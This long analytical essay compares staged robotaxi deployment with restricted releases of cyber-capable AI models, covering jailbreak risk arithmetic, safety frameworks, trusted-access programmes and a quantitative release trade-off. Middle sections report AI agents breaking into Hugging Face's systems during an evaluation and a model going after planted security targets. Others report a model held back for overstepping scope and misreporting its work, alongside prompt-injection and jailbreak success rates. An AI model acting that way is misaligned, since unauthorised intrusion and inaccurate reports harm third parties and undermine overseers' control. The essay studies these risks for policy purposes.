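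Because users can share jailbreaks, limiting the number of users can reduce risk more than proportionally. Suppose each user has a one-in-10-million chance of finding and sharing a universal jailbreak at the start of the year, and a shared jailbreak makes attacks ten times as likely to succeed. The chance that somebody shares one is 63% with 10 million users and 10% with one million. Cutting the number of users by a factor of ten then lowers the expected number of successful attacks by a factor of 36, provided the proportion of malicious users stays the same.

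Queries are also a less consistent unit than miles. A user may ask for a synonym in one query and use the next to start an AI agent, a model that carries out a task by itself and may use software tools hundreds of times. If users switch from questions to agents, exposure can rise even as the number of queries falls. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because what a model can do depends on its prompts and the tools people connect to it.

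The worst outcomes also differ. A robotaxi crash usually injures a few people, so a fleet's total harm builds up over many crashes. Shevlane and colleagues are concerned with single disasters that kill tens of thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They warn that a sufficiently capable and badly aligned model could pose such a risk even in "a restrictive and scaled-back deployment". If one running copy is enough to cause a disaster, halving the number of queries would do little to reduce the risk.

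Developers also learn little about such risks from experience. Suppose an attack that kills 10,000 people has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, which amounts to 10 expected deaths a year. The chance of a decade without an attack would then be about 99%. At ten times that risk, it would still be about 90%, so the developer could hardly tell the two risks apart before an attack happened.

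Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who both work in the US Federal Reserve system, reach a similar conclusion about fleets of agents in a preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They calculate an agent's expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the damage spreads. If many agents share one model, adding more of them doesn't dilute the risk from a common defect, as with robotaxis that run the same software. They also argue that monitoring can't replace prevention when harm is irreversible. This follows almost directly from their assumption that a reviewer can't stop the irreversible action in time, so the argument is weaker when a person can approve the action first.

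All these limits also depend on the developer running the model itself, as Waymo runs its cars. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can no longer count the queries, ban a user or withdraw a bad release. It also can't protect the safeguards, because anyone with the weights can alter the model's internal activity, which is how Angell and colleagues made their unsafe versions without further training. The safety case of Clymer and colleagues doesn't apply to published weights because it covers only safeguards on models that people reach through the developer's service.

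Restricting where an online service is available does little to limit its risk. A robotaxi in Phoenix can't hit anyone in Atlanta, but a person in one country can use a model to attack a hospital's computers in another. A developer can block whole countries, but users can disguise where they are, and a jailbreak that works in one place works everywhere. Deciding which groups of people may use a model, and with which tools, is a closer equivalent to dividing a robotaxi fleet's miles among cities.

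## Staged and restricted releases of AI models

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, but withheld the full version for fear of malicious use, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Over the next nine months it released progressively larger versions, and it was ready to change the plan if a partner found a problem or someone misused a version already released. Other groups had published even bigger models by the time OpenAI released the full model.

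GPT-2's stages were separate models of increasing size, and anyone who downloaded one could keep it. For their most capable models, the leading American developers now mostly use staged access instead. They run the model on their own computers and open it to selected users first, then to wider groups. They can also withdraw access, much as Waymo can order its cars off a freeway.

### What safety frameworks say about access

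Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists what these policies share. Developers plan to test models during training and both before and after deployment, and commit to halting development if a worrying capability appears before they have safeguards for it.

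The frameworks include restricted access as one of several safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed limiting risky capabilities to trusted users, alongside training models to refuse and monitoring their use. Microsoft's 2025 framework mentioned phased release and trusted users for models with new or advanced capabilities. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to give trusted users a version with weaker safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists trusted access among the mitigations for that model.

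Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its examples of safety measures include opening a model only to vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, and not publishing the weights at first. A signatory that finds a model's risk unacceptable must act, for instance by restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it.

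None of these 2025 texts sets a maximum number of users, queries or running copies. Under the AI Act, a model that reaches 10,000 registered business users in the EU becomes more likely to count as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties, but its provider can still add more customers.

Leaving the number unspecified makes some sense for deliberate misuse, where vetting users works better than a general cap. It makes less sense for the model's own mistakes, because a developer could calculate a query cap for those. The frameworks don't require one.

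### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company didn't plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

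Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The full amount would buy 800 billion output tokens (word fragments) at the price Anthropic set for later use. The programme therefore limited who could use the model much more tightly than how much they could use it.

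By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. On 2 June the company invited about 150 more organisations, which would bring the total to roughly 200. Many of the new organisations came from industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements before getting access, and a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly received access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

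Anthropic said only that this expansion followed several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It didn't tie the expansion to a measured result, such as a number of queries without misuse.

It did make general access conditional on safeguards strong enough to prevent people from misusing the model's cyber skills. In April it planned to test new safeguards first on a less dangerous model from its Opus series, a sensible way to find their weaknesses before much depends on them. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built good enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

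A week later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and kept Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions, for approved organisations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that the company was being deliberately conservative and that, as a result, Fable 5 might not handle even some legitimate security work. By 12 June, Anthropic was describing Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

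Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company considered this safe enough. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic thought somebody probably would in time. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to detect and stop the attacks that got through. This is a weaker standard than preventing misuse, and Anthropic may have concluded that no developer could meet the stronger one.

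The restricted programme has since become more formal. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company already had a Cyber Verification Program, which let organisations use its Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. On 6 October the company launched an expanded version with three tiers, all including Mythos 5.1. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work, while Glasswing's members move to the Specialized Access tier.

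### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but restricted what most people could do with it. On 7 August, the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

A model reaches Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

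In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had become its first model at this level. In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that worked when a browser opened a file. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine.

*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Astra launched on 3 September, first to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. According to Fortune (2026), only a handful of partners, the "alpha testers", got the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to extend advanced cyber work to users of Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defenders, but gave no date and specified no test result that would trigger this step.

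Everyone else gets a model that should refuse dangerous requests, with filters around it. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with ten tricks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI relies on other safeguards to catch requests that get through, including classifiers that scan for misuse and stricter refusals for accounts that look risky.

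The safeguards also interfere with harmless work. OpenAI expected more interference at launch than it ultimately wants, and plans to loosen the checks as it calibrates them. This is similar to starting a robotaxi in a narrow operational design domain (ODD) and adding roads later.

### Limits inside OpenAI and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Vetting users does not prevent a model from taking unauthorised actions by itself. OpenAI treats such actions as a separate path to severe harm. The risk exists even before release, because the company's own researchers run the model.

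In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then examined the other workloads one by one.

OpenAI also paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back certain larger runs for future versions of Astra until it had set stricter standards for their training environment, and restarted a large one on 28 August. Waymo similarly stopped all freeway driving in the spring and then resumed it gradually. OpenAI had to take these steps before the public had used Astra.

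In later tests of Astra, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in and added tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI still monitors Astra's reasoning and actions in public use, and automatically stops activity that looks unauthorised.

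In late September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company also briefly paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

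OpenAI could in principle have released GPT-6.1 to a few trusted partners, as it did with Astra's cyber capabilities. But a trusted bank may give a model access to important systems, so a model that oversteps its instructions could do more damage there than in a hobbyist's account. For a model with this kind of fault, holding back the release makes more sense than limiting it to carefully chosen users.

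On 17 November, after nearly two months' wait, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, making it widely available straight away. According to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers could use the model from that day, as could developers through OpenAI's programming interface (API).

### Gemini 4 Argon

When Google finished Gemini 4 Argon, it already had a restricted programme, the Fairwind Program, which it had launched on 2 September to give defenders an earlier model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Flynn (2026) explained in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that governments, operators of critical infrastructure and core technology platforms would come first. Members agree to allow access only to their security, incident response and penetration testing teams, and to use protections such as multi-factor authentication.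 The programme had more than 650 partners worldwide, over three times as many as Glasswing had in June.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new model on 30 September, with Fairwind members getting access first. According to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, Google said it would use feedback from early testers to strengthen the safeguards before widening access, but set no date. The company was also taking part in a voluntary US government process for access to powerful models before release.

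The restricted phase lasted about two weeks. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Consumers needed a Google AI Pro or Ultra subscription, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*, and Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reported that free users still had no access. A Pro subscription costs $20 a month in the US, which would hardly deter an attacker, so the subscription requirement probably had more to do with revenue and computing capacity than with safety.

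Google improved its safeguards as it widened the release, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*. One layer analyses the request and the surrounding conversation, another checks inside the model for signs that a harmless-looking input is dangerous, and a third monitors the model's reasoning and can end the conversation. In tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, Argon followed the hidden instructions 0.7% of the time. If that rate held independently for each page, an agent that read 100 such pages would have about a 50% chance of following the instructions on at least one.

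Two weeks of use by vetted defenders is also a weak test of safeguards against attackers. The members are chosen for being trustworthy, so their ordinary use includes few attempts at misuse. To find out how the model will hold up among the general public, Google needs people to attack it deliberately. Waymo has less of this problem because the first cars with a new release drive among the same road users as the rest of the fleet.

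### The case for giving defenders access first

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all want defenders to benefit from models that could also help attackers. A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, who can repair it if they find it before the attacker does. Flynn calls this head start a "vital adaptation window".

The value of a head start depends on how fast people can fix the flaws the model finds. By May, the Glasswing partners were finding flaws faster than people could verify, disclose and patch them. Suppose a model quickly finds 10,000 flaws and defenders can fix 500 a week. After a two-week head start, 9,000 would still be open, and fixing all 10,000 would take 20 weeks. Defenders can fix the most dangerous flaws first, but people still have to install the patches.

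Argon's two weeks look short by this measure. But some defenders had had access to Mythos Preview for six months when Google opened Argon to the public, and the public version of Argon should refuse to write exploits. A head start also matters less when a new model is only slightly better than one that attackers can already use.

The first developer doesn't control when the head start ends, because another developer may release a comparable model without safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI described similar abilities in Astra only three months later, though it restricted them. Staging can still be worthwhile, because a flaw that defenders have fixed stays fixed no matter who releases the next model.

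### The objection that developers choose who benefits

Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI was already deciding which security researchers could use its less restricted models. A company that gets access can repair its products before its competitors do. If it sells security services, it can also offer customers something that a rival without access can't.

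Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among Glasswing's eleven launch partners, and all four have invested in Anthropic or agreed to. So much of the world's software depends on them that a neutral committee would probably have chosen them too, but Anthropic made the choice itself and had a commercial interest in these companies.

Glasswing left out most defenders. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and Glasswing's 200 organisations are at most 0.1% of that number. Outsiders do benefit when members repair widely used software. A fix to the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, also protects a small hospital that isn't a member, but it doesn't help with flaws in software the hospital commissioned for itself.

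Restrictions can also hinder research on the risks. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2, argued in 2019 that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, MIT Technology Review reported.

ARI, a US advocacy group, wants independent checks before deployment to replace voluntary oversight by the developers. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with members from industry and government might eventually be best placed to run projects like Glasswing. Such a body could publish its admission criteria and hear appeals. It would probably decide more slowly, though, which matters when the head start may last only months.

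### Regional availability

On 12 June, the US government overruled Anthropic's choice of who could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Bove (2026) reported that global access to Fable 5 was back by 1 July.

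This was a legal restriction based on nationality, not a developer's decision to restrict access by region for safety. It does show that such a limit is hard to apply to an online service. Anthropic apparently couldn't separate foreign nationals from Americans quickly enough, so the order led to a shutdown for all users.

None of the three developers gave region as a safety criterion for the 2026 releases. Anthropic chose the new Glasswing members largely by how much damage an attack on them could do, and intended to include more countries. Google has Fairwind partners around the world and opened Argon to paying developers globally.

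The closest case to spreading AI use among regions to learn about risk is a rule Anthropic introduced in September 2025. Under the rule, Anthropic refuses to serve companies that are majority-owned from countries it doesn't support, such as China, even if the companies are based elsewhere. Anthropic gave legal, regulatory and security reasons, so safety was at most part of the motive. The rule also depends on who owns the customer rather than on how use is spread among regions.

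Dividing use by language might be more useful than dividing it by country. A model's filters may miss more harmful requests in a language with little training data, and its medical advice may be worse in that language. A developer could limit use in that language until it had tested the model further, as Waymo can assign fewer miles to a city where its cars have driven little.

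## What the limits cost, and how they change the decision to release

A developer with a new system can release it widely, release it under limits, or wait. With a limited release, the developer can learn whether the system is safe while exposing few people to it. But the limits also keep other people from using a system that may be safer than what they have now.

### Three options for one robotaxi release

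Suppose a company's robotaxi fleet could drive 200 million miles in the coming year, and human drivers will cover any of those miles that the fleet doesn't. Human drivers have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles. The company's reviewers estimate a 70% chance that the new system is safe and will have 0.05 serious crashes per million miles, a quarter of the human rate. They estimate a 30% chance that it has a hidden weakness and will have 1 per million, five times the human rate.

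If the company releases the system widely, the robotaxis drive 50 million miles in the first quarter. A dangerous system would have about 50 serious crashes by then, so the company would withdraw it and leave the rest of the year's driving to people. Under a limited release, the robotaxis drive 5 million miles in the first quarter, and the company then expands to the whole fleet unless the robotaxis have had two or more serious crashes. If the company waits, people do all the driving and it learns nothing new.

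The table gives the expected number of serious crashes over the year, including those of the human drivers:

| Option | If the system is safe (70%) | If it is dangerous (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release widely | 10 | 80 | 31 |
| Release under limits | 17 | 49 | 27 |
| Wait | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The limited release does best on average, even though the two-crash rule stops a safe system 3% of the time and lets a dangerous one through 4% of the time. If the system is safe, the limit also leads to more crashes, since 9 of the 17 happen in the first quarter on the 45 million miles that people drive instead of the robotaxis.

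Without results from a trial, the company would have to decide about the last 150 million miles on its original beliefs. Those give an average rate of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.335 serious crashes per million miles, which is higher than the human rate, so it would leave the driving to people and expect 30 serious crashes. With the results from the first 5 million miles, it can expect 16. The trial should therefore prevent about 14 serious crashes later in the year, but it adds about 0.7 in the first quarter compared with human drivers over the same 5 million miles.

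*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies similar reasoning to firms deciding whether to deploy AI, pilot it or wait. In its model, a pilot is valuable only because it improves the firm's position when it later decides whether to deploy. Likewise, a robotaxi company that would expand whatever happened in the first quarter gains no safety from the results.

The ranking changes if the company is more confident that the system is safe. With a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, the averages are 17 for a wide release, 20 for a limited one and 40 for waiting. The average crash rate is then 0.145, below the human rate, so each additional robotaxi mile lowers expected harm and adds evidence. Whenever the average rate is below the human rate, a wide release leads to the fewest expected crashes, and the company needs another reason to justify a cap, such as avoiding a small chance of a disastrous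 year.

How soon the company reviews the results also matters. If it did so after one month instead of three, with the same 5-million-mile limit, the averages would be 23 for a wide release and 24 for a limited one. Fast detection and withdrawal can partly replace a cap, but Waymo's slow response to the freeway entries in autumn 2026 suggests that a company shouldn't rely on reacting quickly.

If the developer can't withdraw the system at all, a wide release averages 67 serious crashes, far more than waiting does. An AI developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw it.

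### The RAND case for releasing early

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the best-known argument against waiting in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared how many people would die on US roads if automated cars were allowed once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Waiting for 75% or 90% did not lead to fewer deaths in the long run under any of the conditions they tried, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

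RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) says that they examined 500 scenarios, and describes two of them in detail:

| | Introduce when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars keep improving and are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Adoption is faster in the late scenario, but not fast enough to make up for starting 20 years later. The difference is 520,000 lives, or an average of 26,000 for each year of delay.

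The model in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) calculates deaths from assumptions that the user supplies, so its results aren't forecasts. The user chooses how fast automated cars spread and improve, whether those already on the road can be upgraded, whether people travel more because of them, and how safe other cars become.

The most important assumption is that the cars need widespread use to improve quickly. Kalra and Groves found that waiting led to about as few deaths as early release only if safety could improve rapidly without widespread use, which they considered implausible. Waymo's record now gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Its first large study found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over just 7.1 million miles, and even today its fleet drives less than 0.01% of the 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. This suggests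 that a developer can get well past a 10% improvement over human drivers with a small fleet, though the evidence isn't decisive, because Waymo works in selected areas and still can't compare deaths separately.

The model also assumes that everybody knows how safe the cars are when they go on sale. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, point this out and instead treat safety at launch as uncertain. A 10% improvement would be especially hard to verify. For deaths, a developer would need about 25 billion miles of driving to have even a 50% chance of confirming it at 95% confidence. Waymo's fleet would take roughly 125 years to drive that far at its present pace. RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted method for telling when a car has reached a given level of safety.

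The study compares early and late introduction to the general public, so it doesn't estimate the effects of a limited release. A cap on one company's new release need not lead to anything like 26,000 extra deaths a year, because that figure assumes that automated driving arrives later everywhere. The number would be closer to 26,000 if regulators capped every company for years and the industry stopped investing.

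Kalra herself supported limits. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), she told Congress that exposure should grow as the cars meet stricter safety criteria. She suggested starting with pilots on easy routes, in good weather and at limited speeds, and compared this to a learner's permit for teenage drivers. When *The Enemy of Good* came out later that year, she said the right point for release probably lay between cars that are just better than average and cars that are nearly perfect. One reason was that a backlash after a single crash could halt the industry and lead to even more deaths.

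RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

### Harm that an average can hide

The three-option example counts every serious crash equally, regardless of who gets hurt or what the car did wrong. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that automated cars should do less harm overall than human drivers, but must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people or driving negligently.

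One hypothetical example is a car that halves road deaths, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. A researcher gives another example, a car that saves 1,000 occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives on balance, yet the public might well reject it.

Kalra described a real case, airbags, in her testimony. The US government estimated that airbags saved 8,369 lives between 1987 and 2001. It also attributed 291 deaths to them between 1990 and July 2008, mainly because manufacturers had to make them inflate hard enough to protect an adult man without a seat belt. Small women, children and elderly people were especially at risk. Many Americans objected that airbags saved healthy adults at the expense of these groups, and manufacturers improved the design partly because of the deaths.

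A good average safety record doesn't excuse negligence either. If a driver runs a red light and kills someone, a court doesn't acquit them for having driven safely for 40 years. Koopman and Widen argue that even saving 1,000 lives doesn't entitle someone to kill one person. They want the law to hold a computer driver to the same standard as a human one, with the manufacturer responsible.

Regulators already look at specific behaviour. Koopman and Widen note that US recalls usually concern a particular defect rather than a vehicle's overall crash rate. Waymo's recalls since then fit this pattern, since its injury crash rate was far below that of human drivers at the time. Koopman also pointed out in Autonomous Vehicle International that Cruise had to shut down after the pedestrian-dragging crash, even though it claimed, based on its own data, to be much safer than human drivers.

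A mileage cap reduces the harm to children near school buses by the same proportion as the harm to everyone else, so it doesn't make the distribution of harm any fairer. A scope restriction can remove the particular danger to those children.

Koopman and Widen don't fully resolve what to do when protecting one group means more people die overall. They want developers to minimise or eliminate shifts in risk, even if this limits the total safety benefit. This is reasonable when a developer could fix the problem at modest cost, as with airbags that inflate less forcefully. It is harder to defend if the only alternative is to leave the driving to people who would kill many more pedestrians and passengers.

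A limited release also puts the risk on people early in the rollout and gives the benefit to people later. In the example, people who share the road with the first robotaxis face an expected 0.7 extra serious crashes, while people later in the year benefit from the 14 avoided crashes. Koopman and Widen call this kind of trade ethically controversial. Koopman and Wagner would require the expected level of safety to be acceptable from the start, with monitoring to reduce the remaining uncertainty. If "acceptable" means no worse than human drivers, the system in the example would fail this requirement. The company would have to raise its confidence that the system is safe from 70% to about 84% before launch, through simulation, test tracks or driving with trained staff at the wheel.

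### Idle cars, uneven service and extra software

The most direct practical drawback of a cap is slower learning. A fleet limited to 5 million miles a quarter would take almost 14 years to drive the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated are needed to assess its death rate. It would encounter a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles only about twice a year.

Kalra described a way for some developers to learn without this exposure. In "shadow mode", the software decides what it would do while a person drives, and engineers compare its decisions with the driver's. A carmaker with many customers can collect data from millions of miles of driving this way. But shadow mode doesn't show how other road users would have reacted to the software's choices. Kalra warned that researchers still had to validate the method and that a company without a fleet of human-driven cars might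 not be able to use it.

A cap also leaves cars unused. At Waymo's average of 860 miles a week, about 450 cars would reach a cap of 5 million miles a quarter, so a company with Waymo's 4,488 vehicles would leave about 4,000 parked. If each parked car cost an illustrative $50 a day in financing, storage and maintenance, the company would lose about $18 million a quarter, before counting lost fares. It could avoid much of this cost by ordering cars later, but then it couldn't expand quickly if the results were good.

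Limits by location make service uneven. Liu, Boyd and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that Waymo was open to the public in ten US cities in early 2026. Only four of its markets had freeway driving in May, just before the company suspended it. People elsewhere had a slower service or none. If the cars are safer than human drivers, residents of cities without them also miss the safety benefit. A freeway pause mostly affects people making longer trips.

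Phased rollout means supporting more than one version of the software at once. With ten releases a year on the four-week plan described earlier, a fleet would run both old and new software for about 30 weeks a year. During that time staff have to monitor both versions, and if both contain the same dangerous defect, engineers may have to prepare and test two fixes. Each version also accumulates only part of the fleet's miles, so there is less evidence about each.

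Raising a limit also takes work. Favarò and colleagues describe parallel reviews of whether Waymo's operations and incident response can support what a new release makes possible, such as freeway driving. A company has to repeat at least some of this work each time it raises a limit. Taking fewer, larger steps saves effort but exposes more people to any remaining risk at each step.

### Growth targets and competitors

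In May 2026 Waymo was providing 500,000 rides a week and wanted to pass one million paid rides a week by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*. To double in about seven months, it would have to grow by more than 2% a week. The newspaper described freeway and airport access as important for the company's expansion, so suspending freeway rides made that growth harder.

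A company should raise a safety limit only when the evidence supports it, and that evidence may not arrive in time to meet a growth target. Suppose a company needs a higher cap by October to meet its target for December, but one of its cars has a serious crash in September. The executives can miss the target or find reasons why the crash shouldn't count. They are more likely to discount the crash if their bonuses or the company's valuation depend on growth.

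Waymo stopped all freeway driving twice in the year of its target, which counts against the idea that growth always takes priority. But it also continued the freeway service for about five weeks in the autumn while its vehicles kept entering closed lanes. No public evidence shows that the target influenced either decision. Outsiders can't rule it out, because when Waymo described its process in 2020, executives responsible for launching the product were also among those deciding on safety.

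AI developers also face pressure from each other. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

The reasoning resembles the three-option example, with a competitor's model in place of the human drivers. If Anthropic waits and people use a more dangerous model instead, waiting may do more harm than releasing. But competitors can make the same argument about Anthropic, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses even if everyone would prefer a slower pace. The argument is also weaker for a leading developer, because a new capability may not be available elsewhere yet.

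After dropping the pledge, Anthropic could still limit releases. In April it chose the middle option and restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Restricted access can limit misuse by customers, but it does less to reduce risks that arise inside the company during development, which the old pledge also covered.

An AI developer may also learn less from a limited release than a robotaxi company does, because a few months without incident provide little evidence about rare disasters. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) notes that people still grow more optimistic about technologies with rare, extreme harms as long as no disaster happens. If a developer widens access because of that optimism, it accepts the drawbacks of a limited release without getting much of the benefit.

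### Do limits make approval too easy?

A board that can only approve or refuse a full release would probably refuse a system with a 30% chance of being five times as dangerous as human drivers. If it can approve 5 million miles instead of 200 million, it may allow the release. Critics can reasonably object that the limit has become a substitute for evidence. Once the cars are on the road, the company's customers, staff and thousands of idle vehicles all create pressure to raise the limit, and each increase looks small compared with the last.

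Kalra told Congress that a lower safety threshold might be acceptable for early demonstration projects in controlled environments, with a higher one for widespread use. She compared this to drug trials, in which each phase exposes more people and has stricter requirements. The comparison supports staged approval, but people volunteer for drug trials, while pedestrians don't agree to take part in a robotaxi trial and may not know it is happening.

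Some of the evidence about a system's safety can come only from the road, so a board has to accept some uncertainty or never approve anything. Kalra warned that if regulators demanded near-perfect cars before widespread use, they could deny developers the driving experience needed to build such cars. The objection to releasing a system under a limit is strongest where the developer could have reduced the uncertainty more safely, for example with more months of simulation, but used the limit to avoid the delay.

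Published triggers would help outsiders tell a real trial from an excuse. In a talk, Koopman (2024) recommended that companies build trust by stating their release criteria in advance and tracking the results. The company in the example could announce that it will drive 5 million miles in the first quarter, then expand if its cars have had at most one serious crash and suspend the service otherwise. Anyone could then calculate, before the first ride, that a system with 1 serious crash per million miles has a 4% chance of passing. A city that found this too high could ask for a longer trial or a stricter rule.

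If a company published its caps and targets, outsiders with reliable figures for miles and crashes could check whether it kept to them. They can't do this for Waymo, which publishes neither.

A company that publishes a trigger may neglect whatever the trigger doesn't measure, so the rule needs to let the company stop earlier for reasons it didn't foresee. Any exception that allows expansion despite a failed trigger should require a public explanation, or the trigger will do little to constrain the company.

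A company can also change a published rule, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Because the pledge was public, journalists and competitors could see what had changed and argue about the reasons.
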